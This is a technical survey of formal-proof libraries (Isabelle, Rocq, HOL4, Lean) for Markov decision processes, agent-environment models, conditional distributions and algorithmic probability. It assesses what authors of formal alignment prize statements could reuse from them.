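The guarantee holds wherever the values came from. Suppose an unverified program proposes 17.99 for A and 19.99 for B. One exact round gives 17.991 and 19.991, a change of 0.001, so the new values are within 0.009 of the optimum. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use this to save time, because their exact programs represent numbers as fractions that get longer with every round. On 47 problems from a planning competition, exact value iteration solved 24 within the limits of four hours and 4 GB of memory. The same algorithm with ordinary floating-point numbers solved 41, but rounding errors void the guarantee.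 When a fast unverified program computed the values and the verified one ran only the last round, the pair solved up to 40 with the guarantee intact.

They listed larger state spaces and better arithmetic as future work, and there has been progress on both. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz presented a verified algorithm for factored MDPs at the AAAI conference in 2025. Factored MDPs describe each state by the values of several variables, so 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million states. Another verified program uses floating-point arithmetic with controlled rounding to run interval iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on each value.

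### Two definitions of value

*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) and *CertRL*, a Rocq library (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020), formalize finite MDPs. Both define the value of a policy as the sum of the discounted expected rewards at each step, without using a measure on trajectories.

One policy in the two-state example with γ = 0.9 is to toss a fair coin at every step in A and move on tails. At step k, counting from 0, the agent is still in A with probability 1/2ᵏ, so its expected reward is 2 − 1.5/2ᵏ. The formula gives the discounted sum of these rewards as 20 − 1.5/0.55, or about 17.27.

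The other way is to average over whole trajectories. An agent that stays k times and then moves collects 10 + 8 × 0.9ᵏ in total, and this happens with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The average over all k is 10 + 4/0.55, again about 17.27. Unlike the first calculation, this one also shows how the total varies. For example, the agent has a 75% chance of collecting more than 17, because it does so if it moves at step 0 or step 1.

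Vajjha and colleagues argue that the definition by trajectories is hard to work with, and unnecessary because people rarely make statements about all trajectories at once. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz reply that it is more natural and is the textbook's definition. They also prove that the two definitions agree for every policy when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Either definition works for a prize statement about expected reward, although a reader of the formula that avoids trajectories has to see why it gives the expected reward.

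A statement in alignment theory may well be about something else, such as the probability that an agent ever causes a catastrophe. With a measure on trajectories, this is the probability of a set of trajectories. Without one, the statement's author could change the MDP so that the agent never leaves the catastrophic state, then take the limit of the probability of being there at step n. This gives the right answer but adds another ad hoc definition to check.

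### What each "optimal policy" has to beat

The three formalizations also differ in ways that affect what their theorems mean.

| | Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, Isabelle | Chevallier and Fleuriot, Isabelle | Vajjha and colleagues, Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | countably many | finitely many | finitely many |
| An action is | a label | a distribution over next states | a label |
| Actions per state | countably many | finitely many | finitely many |
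| Reward depends on | state and action | state, action and next state | state, action and next state |
| Value comes from | trajectories | expected rewards at each step | expected rewards at each step |
| Rivals of an optimal policy | all policies, including random ones and ones with memory | deterministic stationary policies | deterministic stationary policies |

The two-state example has only two deterministic stationary policies, "stay" and "move". The theorems in the last two columns imply that the better of these is worth 18. They don't cover the policy with the coin, or a policy that stays three times and then moves, which is worth about 15.83. The AFP theorem covers both of these and every other policy.

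Vajjha and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and describe their result as convergence to the best stationary policy. They also prove a theorem for agents with a fixed number of steps, and it allows a different deterministic rule at each step. This is necessary in the example, because with γ = 0.9 the agent should move if it has at least three steps left and stay if it has fewer.

For a finite MDP with γ below 1, the wider claim is also true, so the restriction causes no problem unless someone reuses the definition of a policy in a different setting. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two rooms and cannot tell them apart. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 when it picks the correct side, and can try again one step later if it picks the wrong one. With γ = 0.9, a deterministic stationary policy always picks the same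 side and is worth 0.5. Tossing a coin each time is worth about 0.91, and trying one side and then the other is worth 0.95. If a prize statement took its definition of a policy from CertRL and added partial observation, always picking the same side would therefore count as "optimal", even though choosing at random is worth more.

The second row of the table has another problem. Chevallier and Fleuriot follow Hölzl in identifying an action with the probabilities of the states it leads to. Suppose the agent in B can either work honestly for a reward of 2 or commit fraud for a reward of 5, and stays in B either way. Both actions lead to the same distribution, so in this model they are the same action and must have the same reward, and a statement about honesty could not distinguish them. Splitting B into two states that record what the agent did last avoids this.

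CertRL has a smaller oddity of the same kind, because it represents a probability distribution as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Two different lists can describe the same distribution. For example, one list can contain Paris once with probability 1, and another can contain Paris twice with probability ½ each time. A statement that two distributions are equal should therefore compare the total probability of each outcome, not the lists.

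These definitions have been tested. Chevallier and Fleuriot derive the Bellman equation from their definition of value and count this as evidence that the model is right. Vajjha and colleagues define a concrete MDP, in which a turtle collects stars on a five-by-five grid and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and prove that it satisfies their definition. This proof shows that at least one interesting MDP satisfies the assumptions. A similar example would have been a useful check on Li's continuity axiom.

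### Why Isabelle has three definitions

By 2023 Isabelle had three definitions of an MDP, although Hölzl's was already in the shared archive. Chevallier and Fleuriot first tried to build on Hölzl's definition. Its valid states are a finite set within a possibly larger type, so every theorem needed an extra assumption that the state was valid, and every function needed values on invalid states. Chevallier and Fleuriot instead used a finite type, in which every state is valid.

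Chevallier and Fleuriot also wanted to use matrices, because most people in reinforcement learning know them. If T holds the transition probabilities under a policy and r its rewards, the policy's values are (I − γT)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The fixed-point argument requires γT to shorten vectors, but this can fail with Isabelle's standard vectors, which use Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). For the policy that moves in the two-state example, γT turns the vector (0, 1) into (0.9, 0.9), and the Euclidean length grows from 1 to 1.27. If length is measured by the largest entry, it falls from 1 to 0.9. They found a type with this measure among Isabelle's bounded continuous functions and wrote conversions between it and ordinary vectors to reuse the existing theorems about matrices.

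### Learning algorithms in Lean

Value iteration and policy iteration require the transition probabilities, but Q-learning uses only observed transitions and rewards. After each action, the agent observes a reward r and a next state s′, then moves its estimate of that action's value part of the way towards r plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in s′. Q-learning is one of the two algorithms that Zhang proved convergent in Lean. The other, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of a fixed policy.

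Both proofs rely on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which concerns a nonnegative random quantity. If at each step its expected next value, given everything so far, exceeds its current value by at most some error, and the errors have a finite sum, then the quantity converges with probability 1. In the proofs, the quantity measures how far the estimates are from the right answer.

Q-learning could not learn the two-state example from a single run, because once the agent moves to B it can't return and learns nothing more about A. A convergence theorem for a single run must therefore assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which rules out irreversible steps. An author can't use such a theorem as it stands for a statement about an agent that learns to avoid catastrophes, because the agent usually can't undo a catastrophe and try again.

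Mathlib appears to have no definition of an MDP. It has most of the parts, including the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and Markov kernels, which can describe the transitions. A Lean author has to put them together or import a definition from someone else's repository.

### What a prize statement could borrow

The AFP entry is a good basis for a statement about discounted rewards with countably many states. An author can also use it to express a mismatch between the reward an agent maximizes and the reward people wanted it to maximize. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define the MDP and its trajectories before they introduce rewards, so two reward functions can be attached to the same MDP and compared. The theorems take each reward function as given, so they can't show whether it is a good one.

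None of the three formalizations with optimality theorems covers the long-run average reward per step, the usual choice when the future should count as much as the present. An author would have to define it and choose between the upper and the lower limit, because the average doesn't always converge. For example, it has no limit for an agent that alternates between rewards of 1 and 2 in blocks that keep doubling in length. A finite delay also doesn't change the average. In the two-state example, an agent that wastes a million steps in A before it moves has the same average as one that moves at once, and both are optimal.

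Undiscounted total reward has been only partly formalized. Chevallier and Fleuriot allow γ = 1 and prove that the sum converges if the agent is certain to reach a final state within some fixed number of steps. This doesn't cover a game that ends with probability ½ at each step, because the game has no maximum length, even though its expected total reward is finite. Divergent sums are a worse problem, because the proof assistant still assigns them a value.

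Schäffeler and Abdulaziz list partial observation as future work. If actions and observations are countable, an author could model it by treating each finite history of them as a state. There are countably many histories, so the existing theorems would apply. A stationary policy on histories is an agent with perfect memory. The author would still have to prove that this new MDP gives the same expected rewards as the original problem.

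For uncountable state spaces, such as positions in a room, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define MDPs and construct the measure on trajectories, but they prove nothing about rewards there. Their general definition of a policy has a gap. The comment above it describes distributions over the available actions, but the formula allows distributions over all actions. The definition for countable spaces includes the restriction, and a lemma shows that, with probability 1, the agent takes only available actions. That lemma would be false for the general definition. The results about rewards are unaffected because they use the countable definition. But if a prize statement used the general definition and asked for a policy that reaches some goal, a contestant could win with a policy that takes unavailable actions.

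## Is there a general library for agents acting in an environment?

The agent in an MDP sees the current state, which contains everything that helps predict what comes next. Alignment theory often deals with agents that see only part of their environment, so what they did or saw long ago can still help predict what comes next. Mathlib has most of the parts needed to define such an agent in general, and a young Lean library combines them into a definition. An author who needs to model hidden facts about the world, or an environment that can inspect the agent, still has to write part of the definition.

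### Acting on a history

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which may include a reward. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy maps each history to a probability distribution over the next action. An environment maps each history and next action to a probability distribution over the next observation.

The previous section's agent is equally likely to be in a room with its exit on the left or on the right. If the correct door also sticks one time in five, and the agent observes only whether it got out, its first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it tries left and fails, either the exit is on the left and the door stuck (probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), or the exit is on the right (probability 0.5). The probability that the exit is on the left is now 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. Trying left again works with probability 1/6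 × 0.8, about 13%, and trying right works with probability 5/6 × 0.8, about 67%.

The environment consists of probabilities like these, with one distribution for each history and action. The rooms are not part of it, because the history already determines what the agent can expect. A policy that tries left and then right gets out within two steps with probability 0.8, and one that tries left twice does so with probability 0.48.

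### From one step to infinite histories

Policies and environments are both Markov kernels, maps that assign a probability measure to each input. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives the example of weather that is good tomorrow with probability 0.8 if it is good today and 0.4 if it is bad. The probability of each measurable set of outputs must also be a measurable function of the input. This condition holds automatically when there are finitely many inputs and every subset of them is measurable. In general, it lets us average over a random input.

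Mathlib has several ways to combine kernels. Composition applies one kernel after another and gives only the distribution of the final state. If today is good, the day after tomorrow is good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The composition-product gives the joint distribution of the intermediate and final states, so it also gives the probability that tomorrow is good and the next day bad, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

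An author can build the general agent from these parts in five steps:

1. Choose a type of actions and a type of observations, each with its measurable sets.
2. For each n, let the policy be a Markov kernel from the first n + 1 pairs of action and observation to the next action. Add a distribution for the first action.
3. For each n, let the environment be a Markov kernel from those pairs and the new action to the next observation. Add a kernel from the first action to the first observation.
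4. Join the two with the composition-product, which gives a kernel from the history to the next pair. LeanBandits, a Lean project on learning algorithms, calls this kernel "stepKernel".
5. Apply the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to get one probability measure on infinite histories.

Steps 2 and 3 need the condition "IsMarkovKernel", which is easy to leave out. Mathlib's type "Kernel" allows measures of any size, and "IsMarkovKernel" requires them to be probability measures. Without it, a contestant could submit a "policy" that gives measure 0 to every set of actions. Every outcome after the first action would then have measure 0, so this policy would cause a catastrophe with "probability" 0 over any finite number of steps. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem assumes Markov kernels, so it would not apply to this policy.

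### What was hard about the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the proof now in Mathlib. The step-by-step kernels determine the probability of every event that depends on only finitely many entries of the history. Marion extends these probabilities to all measurable events using Carathéodory's extension theorem. This requires proving that if a shrinking sequence of events that each depend on finitely many entries has no infinite history in common, their probabilities tend to 0.

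Suppose instead that the probabilities all stay at or above some ε > 0. Each is an average of conditional probabilities over the possible values of the next entry, so some value of that entry keeps every event's conditional probability at or above ε. Fixing that value and repeating the argument for each later entry produces an infinite history. Each event depends on only finitely many entries, so once those are fixed its conditional probability is 0 or 1. Since it is at least ε, it must be 1, so the history belongs to every event in the sequence.

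This argument is short on paper, but it composes arbitrarily many kernels, and (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are different types in Lean. Even stating that the grouping of three kernels doesn't matter requires explicit conversions between these types. Marion avoided most of these conversions by defining, for any times a and b, a kernel from histories up to a to histories up to b. It copies the part that is already known and samples the rest, or truncates the history if b comes before a. Going from a to b and then from b to c is the same as going from a to c, and this equation can be stated in Lean without conversions.

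The seemingly obvious claim that a random extension of a history x begins with x with probability 1 can't be proved for arbitrary spaces, because the set containing only x may not be measurable. Marion replaced this claim with an equation between two joint distributions, which was enough for the later proofs.

The final definition, "traj", gives the distribution of the complete infinite history from any finite history, even one the agent would never produce. A prize statement can therefore specify what an agent must do after somebody presses its stop button, even if the agent's policy makes that event impossible. Marion wrote that other people would have to use the definitions before anyone could be more certain they were right. The library described below has since used them.

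### Conditional and posterior distributions

Each kernel maps a history to a probability distribution over what comes next. To find the probability of each room after a failed attempt, we had to reason backwards, from the observation to the room. Degenne formalized the general method, called disintegration, which splits the joint distribution of two quantities into the distribution of one and a kernel from it to the other.

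After the agent tries left, the possible pairs of room and result are (left exit, out) with probability 0.4, (left exit, stuck) with 0.1 and (right exit, stuck) with 0.5. Disintegration gives a kernel from results to rooms. For "stuck", the kernel gives probability 1/6 to the room with the left exit and 5/6 to the room with the right exit. This is ordinary division when the result has positive probability. If the agent observes a real number, such as a temperature, each exact value may have probability 0 and the division becomes 0/0. One then has to prove that a suitable kernel exists.

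Degenne's proof divides the space of observations into finitely many pieces, takes a ratio of probabilities on each piece, and repeats this with finer pieces. A martingale convergence theorem, already in Mathlib, shows that the ratios converge almost everywhere. Mathlib uses the result to define conditional distributions and posteriors. A posterior is a kernel from data to parameters, built from a prior over parameters and a kernel from parameters to data.

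Disintegration can fail, so Mathlib's theorem assumes that the quantity whose conditional distribution we want takes values in a standard Borel space. Such a space has the same measurable structure as some subset of the real line. Finite sets, the natural numbers, the real numbers and infinite sequences of any of these qualify. For a kernel with uncountably many inputs, rather than a single measure, the quantity we condition on must also take values in a space whose measurable sets are generated by a countable collection.

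Defining a posterior over environments requires the environments to form a standard Borel space. They do if there are countably many actions and observations, because an environment is then a countable list of distributions. The prior is a separate problem, which the next section discusses.

A conditional distribution is unique only up to events of probability 0. If a prize statement uses one to describe an agent after a history with probability 0, its meaning depends on an arbitrary choice made inside Mathlib. The statement should use "traj" or the policy's own kernel for such histories instead.

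### The same parts in Isabelle

In *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Hölzl constructs random processes on arbitrary state spaces from a Markov kernel. The construction resembles a recursive program that draws the next state, runs the process from there, and puts the new state at the front of the result. One example is a particle whose next position follows a normal distribution around its current one, with a spread that halves at every step. Hölzl proves that the whole process is a Markov kernel in its starting state, so it can be a component of a larger process.

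These processes have no actions. An author could add an agent by using the history as the state. Each step would then draw an action from the policy and an observation from the environment, and append both to the history. This would produce an infinite sequence of longer and longer histories, which the author would have to convert into one infinite history.

Hölzl also relies on the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, and chose it over a more flexible extension theorem already in Isabelle because that theorem restricts the state spaces. Isabelle's logic requires every entry of the sequence to have the same type, so the user doesn't need Marion's conversions. However, a kernel that extends a history takes a whole infinite sequence as input and ignores everything after the present. Marion considers this approach easier to manipulate but less natural.

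According to Degenne, the general formalizations of kernels in Isabelle and Rocq are mostly used for programming language theory and don't cover disintegration. Michikazu Hirata has formalized disintegration in Isabelle in a separate AFP entry. Anyone working in Isabelle therefore has to connect Hölzl's processes to Hirata's conditional distributions, while in Mathlib processes and conditional distributions already use the same type of kernel.

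### When the policy itself is random

A policy can itself be random, for example because a training process produces it or because one agent is uncertain about another's policy. To find the distribution of the next action, we draw a policy f and apply it to a history h, which requires f(h) to be measurable in f and h together. Vandikas and Sotoudeh point out in *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4* that no choice of measurable sets on a space of functions guarantees this in general.

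Many authors can avoid the problem. If there are countably many histories, the usual measurable sets on the space of policies suffice. If the policies depend on finitely many real parameters, like the weights of a neural network, an author can randomize the parameters and require the policy to be jointly measurable in the parameters and the history. The problem remains for an author who wants distributions over all policies on uncountably many histories.

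Quasi-Borel spaces solve it by starting from random variables instead of measurable sets. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a chosen collection of functions from the real numbers to X. The collection must contain every constant function. It must also contain any function made by applying a measurable function on the real numbers and then a member of the collection, or by gluing together countably many members on separate measurable pieces of the real line. A random policy assigns a policy to each real number r so that the action depends in a permitted way on r and the history together. Applying a random policy to a random history always gives a permitted random action.

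Vandikas and Sotoudeh's Lean version has more than 8,000 lines and builds on Mathlib, but it is in their own repository. An older version by Hirata, Yasuhiko Minamide and Tetsuya Sato is in the AFP and includes a worked application to Bayesian linear regression, which the Lean version lacks. Mathlib's theorems about conditional distributions are for ordinary measurable spaces, so anyone who wants a posterior over such policies would have to prove results that neither version includes.

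### The closest thing to a library of agents

The Lean Machine Learning tutorial *Defining an Algorithm* presents a Lean library with almost exactly the definition built above. The library's `Algorithm` structure contains a distribution for the first action and a Markov kernel from each finite history to the next action. `Environment` contains the matching kernels for feedback, which can have any type, including an observation paired with a reward.

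A third definition, "IsAlgEnvSeq", takes a sequence of random actions and a sequence of random feedback, and requires them to have the conditional distributions that the algorithm and environment specify. Users can prove theorems about any such pair of sequences without knowing its construction. LeanBandits proves that the Ionescu-Tulcea measure satisfies the condition, so such a pair always exists. It also proves that any two pairs satisfying the condition have the same joint distribution. Together, these results are good evidence that the definition describes a single process, and the right one. The action and feedback spaces must be nonempty and standard Borel, because the definition uses Mathlib's conditional distributions.

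The library's first results concern bandits, problems in which the reward depends only on the current action, or "arm". The UCB algorithm tries every arm once, then picks the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent tries that arm. The main theorem bounds the expected value of UCB's regret, which is the mean reward of the best arm times the number of steps, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms it chose. For arms that differ in mean reward, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

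The definition of regret covers more cases than this theorem, and in some of them it gives misleading values. Suppose there are infinitely many arms and arm n always gives a reward of n. The mean rewards have no upper bound, and Lean uses the placeholder value 0 for the least upper bound of such a set. An agent that pulls arm 1 ten times then has a regret of 0 − 10 = −10, which looks excellent even though no arm gives a smaller reward. The UCB theorem rules this out by assuming finitely many arms and rewards that rarely stray far from their means. An author who reuses the definition would have to add such assumptions.

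Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* describes the project as in its early stages and schedules MDPs for the second year and multi-agent learning for the third. One of the project's aims is to let AI systems prove new results without risking the use of a wrongly formalized definition. So far, its definition of an agent has had few users outside bandit theory. LeanBandits, which Degenne and Rauber describe in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, contains the same two structures, so the two projects are not independent tests of them.

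Isabelle has a narrower definition. *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2025) fixes a finite set of arms, a mean reward for each arm, and a best arm. This is enough to define regret, but not to model an environment that reacts to the history.

| Part of the definition | What a Lean author can do |
|---|---|
| Markov kernels and ways to combine them | import them from Mathlib |
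| Probability measure on infinite histories | import it from Mathlib |
| Conditional and posterior distributions | import them from Mathlib, for standard Borel spaces |
| Policies and environments that use the whole history | import them from Lean Machine Learning |
| Random policies on uncountable histories | build on Vandikas and Sotoudeh's repository |
| Hidden states | write the definition |
| Environments that depend on the policy | write the definition |

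### Adding a hidden state

Suppose an agent looks after a basement with a water sensor. The agent can repair a leak or cover the sensor, and the sensor reads "dry" either way, so an environment as Lean Machine Learning defines it gives the same feedback in both cases. A statement about this environment can refer to the agent's action but not to whether the basement is flooded, because no part of the definition represents that. Many alignment problems are about the difference between what is true and what the agent or its overseers observe.

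The usual model for such problems is a partially observed MDP, which has a hidden state as well as observations. A formalized version is hard to find. With Mathlib's kernels, the environment could look like this:

```lean
structure HiddenEnv (S A O : Type*)
    [MeasurableSpace S] [MeasurableSpace A]
    [MeasurableSpace O] where
  start : Measure S
  step  : Kernel (S × A) (S × O)
  [probStart  : IsProbabilityMeasure start]
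  [markovStep : IsMarkovKernel step]
```

Here S, A and O are the types of states, actions and observations. The environment draws a state from "start". At each step it takes the current state and the agent's action, and draws a new state and an observation together. The policy can be an "Algorithm" from Lean Machine Learning with O as its feedback type.

To combine the two, the author would record an action, a new state and an observation at every step. The kernel for the next step removes the states from the history, gives the rest to the policy, and passes the resulting action and the latest state to "step". The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem then gives a measure on infinite sequences of these triples, which assigns a probability to the event "the basement never floods". If the author forgot to remove the states, the policy could depend on the true water level. The statement would still look right,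 but it would describe an agent that can't be fooled by covering the sensor.

This sketch leaves at least eight choices open:

- The agent may act first, as in Lean Machine Learning, or observe first. An agent that acts first can't adapt its first action to anything.
- The interaction may go on forever or end. If it has to go on, the author must decide what an agent observes after it has left the room or somebody has switched it off.
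- Utility may depend on observations or on hidden states. If it depends on observations, covering the sensor is as good as repairing the leak.
- The spaces may be countable or more general. Countable spaces remove nearly all the measurability conditions but exclude real-valued sensors.
- The statement may allow all policies or only those that a computer could run.
- The agent may or may not remember its own actions. If it picks a door at random and then forgets which one it tried, a failure tells it nothing about the room.
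- Actions that the agent does not take may or may not have outcomes. The kernels produce an observation only for the action taken. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits* also describes a model in which every arm has its own stream of rewards, whether or not anyone collects them. A claim that an agent would have done better in the same run with another action needs a model of this kind.
- The environment may depend only on the agent's actions, or on its policy too.

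Even with only two options for each choice, there are 256 combinations, and a prize statement has to settle on one of them.

### An environment that reads the policy

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor either fills the closed box or leaves it empty before the agent acts. An author who models this with an ordinary environment has to choose a kernel from the agent's action to the money it receives. If the kernel uses the evidential theorist's probabilities, taking one box is optimal. If it gives the closed box the same chance of being full after either action, taking both is optimal. Choosing the kernel therefore already settles the dispute between the decision theories.

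The author could instead define a function from policies to environments. Lean accepts such a function without a measurability condition, as long as the policy is not random. If the policy takes one box, the function returns an environment in which the closed box is full with probability 0.99 whatever the agent does. If the policy takes both boxes, that probability is 0.01.

"Optimal" now has two meanings. Under the first, we compare each policy in the environment that it produces, and taking one box wins, by $990,000 to $11,000. Under the second, a policy is optimal if the agent couldn't gain by switching while the environment stays fixed. Taking one box is then not optimal, because taking both boxes in the same environment would be worth $991,000. Taking both is optimal in its own environment. The correct answer to a prize question about the "optimal" policy would therefore depend on which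 meaning the author formalized.

In this model, the predictor is given the policy as a function, so it can't distinguish two programs that always act alike, and it can't search the agent's source code for a proof. The environment also can't damage the agent's memory or change its policy. For an agent that is physically part of its environment, an author could describe the whole world as a single random process, such as one of Hölzl's, but would then have to define which part of it is the agent.

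## How far has probability over programs been formalized?

An agent that does not know which environment it is in needs a prior, which gives every possible environment a probability before the agent has observed anything. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every program as a hypothesis about the world and giving shorter programs more weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes prediction by this rule, called Solomonoff induction, as a theoretical ideal for any sequence that a computable process generates. The best-known agent with such a prior is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. Proof assistants now contain much of the theory behind the prior, mostly in a Lean library that first appeared in 2026, but AIXI itself has apparently not been formalized.

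### A machine with three programs

Programs here are strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen machine. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of n repetitions of 01, which a program can output using a loop and the number n. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs, so at least one string of each length has no program shorter than itself.

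The Solomonoff prior gives a program of length n the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and gives a string the total weight of all programs that output it. Suppose a machine has only three programs: 0 outputs a, 10 outputs b, and 110 outputs a. Then a has weight 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and b has weight 1/4. These are also the probabilities of each output if the machine reads its program from fair coin tosses. The remaining 1/8 is the probability that the tosses begin with 111, which leads to no program.

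None of the three programs is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where a program ends. Such a set of programs is called prefix-free, and by Kraft's inequality its weights sum to at most 1. If every string were a program, the strings of each length would contribute 1 to the sum (2 × 1/2 for length 1, 4 × 1/4 for length 2, and so on), and the total would be infinite. If a formalizer forgot the prefix-free condition and added the weights as real numbers, Mathlib would give a divergent sum the placeholder value 0, so an output string with too many programs would be assigned probability 0.

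A second machine could swap the outputs, so that 0 and 110 output b and 10 outputs a. On this machine b has weight 5/8 and a has weight 1/4. The definition of the prior gives no reason to choose one machine over the other.

A related prior uses only the shortest program for x and gives x the weight 2^(−K(x)). On the first machine, a gets weight 1/2 instead of 5/8. By the coding theorem, the two priors differ by at most a constant factor on a universal prefix-free machine, one that can run every program. Authors call both the "universal prior", so a formal statement has to specify which one is meant.

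### Where the missing probability goes

Solomonoff induction uses a monotone machine to predict a sequence symbol by symbol. The machine writes its output as it reads its program and never erases anything. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines the prior M(x) as the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply the program.

Suppose a machine prints 0s forever with probability 1/2, prints 1s forever with probability 1/4, and otherwise prints a single 0 and then nothing. Then M(0) = 3/4, M(00) = 1/2 and M(01) = 0. A probability measure would require M(00) and M(01) to sum to M(0), while a semimeasure only requires that their sum not exceed M(0). Universal machines always lose some probability this way because some of their programs stop writing, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs.

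The ratio M(00)/M(0) gives a probability of 2/3 that another 0 follows the first. Solomonoff also described a way to normalize the values, which gives 1 in this example and, according to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), produces a proper measure. An author can also add "no more output" as a third possible observation, with probability 1/3. Catt (2022) mentions in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that for an agent the missing probability can represent death, because the agent receives nothing more from its environment.

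The choice affects which library definitions an author can use. Mathlib's version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and Lean Machine Learning's "Environment" both require Markov kernels, whose probabilities sum to 1, so an author can use them with the normalized version or the version with an extra observation, but not with the raw semimeasure.

### Formalizations in Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq

Nick Hay wrote one of the first formal proofs in this field, an Isabelle proof concerning the Kraft-Chaitin theorem. Suppose a program lists requests, each consisting of a string and a program length. By the theorem, if the corresponding weights sum to at most 1, some prefix-free machine has a separate program of the requested length for each request. The requests (a, 1), (b, 2) and (a, 3) produce the three-program machine above. Calude (2019), in *Formal Proofs for AIT*, reports that Hay proved a sharper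 form of the theorem, and refers readers to a file on Hay's university page rather than to the AFP.

Catt's thesis contains a HOL4 formalization of Kolmogorov complexity by Catt and Michael Norrish, first published in 2021. The formalization builds on HOL4's theory of the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language in which every program is a function. Catt and Norrish define complexity on ordinary and prefix-free universal machines, and prove Kraft's inequality, its converse, and several inequalities about complexity.

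They also prove that no program computes K. If one did, a program could take a number m, search for a string with complexity at least m, and output the first one it found. This program would need a fixed number of bits, c, plus about log₂ m bits to write down m. With c = 1,000 and m = 2,000, it would be about 1,011 bits long but output a string that has no program shorter than 2,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If c is larger, a larger m gives the same contradiction.

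One of the HOL4 theorems has less content than the text around it suggests. Catt states the theorem that 2^(−K(x)) > 0 and connects it to the principle that we should keep every explanation that is consistent with the evidence. But the theorem is true just because every power of 2 is positive. HOL4 gives K(x) an unspecified numerical value when x has no program, so the theorem holds even for a string that the machine can never output, whose weight should be 0. The missing content is in a different theorem in the formalization, which shows that every string has a program on a universal machine.

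The HOL4 work proves that the total weight of all halting programs is at most 1, but it does not define the Solomonoff prior as a sum over programs. Catt lists that prior among the topics still to be formalized.

*A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory* (Lauermann, 2021) takes a different approach, using Rocq without Turing machines or any other model of computation. Rocq's logic is constructive unless axioms are added, so one can treat every function on the natural numbers as computable. Lauermann proves that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and that the strings with short programs form an infinite set that a program can list but no program can decide. The proofs do not cover priors.

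This approach doesn't carry over to ordinary Lean. It assumes an interpreter that can run every function, but Lean's axiom of choice gives functions that no program computes. With such an interpreter, a Lean user could define a function that differs from the n-th function on input n, for every n, and derive a contradiction.

The lack of a shared library affected at least one project. In a 2021 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen explained that a paper with Lean proofs was about an analogue of normalized information distance, a measure of how different two strings are. Formalizing the distance itself would have required Kolmogorov complexity, which Kjos-Hanssen thought nobody had formalized. Catt and Norrish had published their formalization of Kolmogorov complexity earlier that year, but it was in HOL4, so a Lean author could not import it.

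### The Lean library

*Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (Milovanov, 2026) announced the Lean library in February. The library builds on Mathlib's partial recursive functions, the functions obtained from a few basic ones by composition, recursion and unbounded search. The first version covered plain complexity, including a universal machine, the existence of incompressible strings and the uncomputability of K.

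By June the library also covered algorithmic probability. Its description in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, is titled *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* and lists prefix-free machines, the semimeasures they produce, Kraft-Chaitin constructions, and lemmas about mixtures and domination. One semimeasure dominates another if it is at least some fixed positive fraction of the other everywhere. Many of the results use number types that include infinity, so a divergent sum has the value infinity instead of 0. The description explicitly does not claim a finished textbook theory with exact coding-theorem equalities.

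According to its current description, Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, the library now also covers monotone complexity, Solomonoff induction, and the prediction of selected bits, where only some positions in a sequence follow a pattern. Some proofs required correcting published papers. For example, the library contains a counterexample to a lemma that Milovanov used in a 2024 paper on prediction, and gives corrected bounds.

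Other people have started to use the library. The main results of *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (2026) have Lean proofs that use its definition of prefix complexity. In 2021, Kjos-Hanssen had settled for an analogue of information distance. The 2026 paper also specifies the exact commit, or saved state of the code, that it depends on. This is sensible because Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) lists three releases between September and November 2026, two of them numbered 0.2.0.

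### What "up to a constant" leaves open

The usual answer to the problem of the swapped outputs is the invariance theorem. If U is a universal machine and V is any machine, then there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The constant c is the length of a program that lets U simulate V. It may depend on the two machines but not on x, so a formal version must say "there is a c such that for every x". The other order, "for every x there is a c", would be true of any two functions with finite values. Catt and Norrish make the dependence explicit by writing c as a function of U and an index for V.

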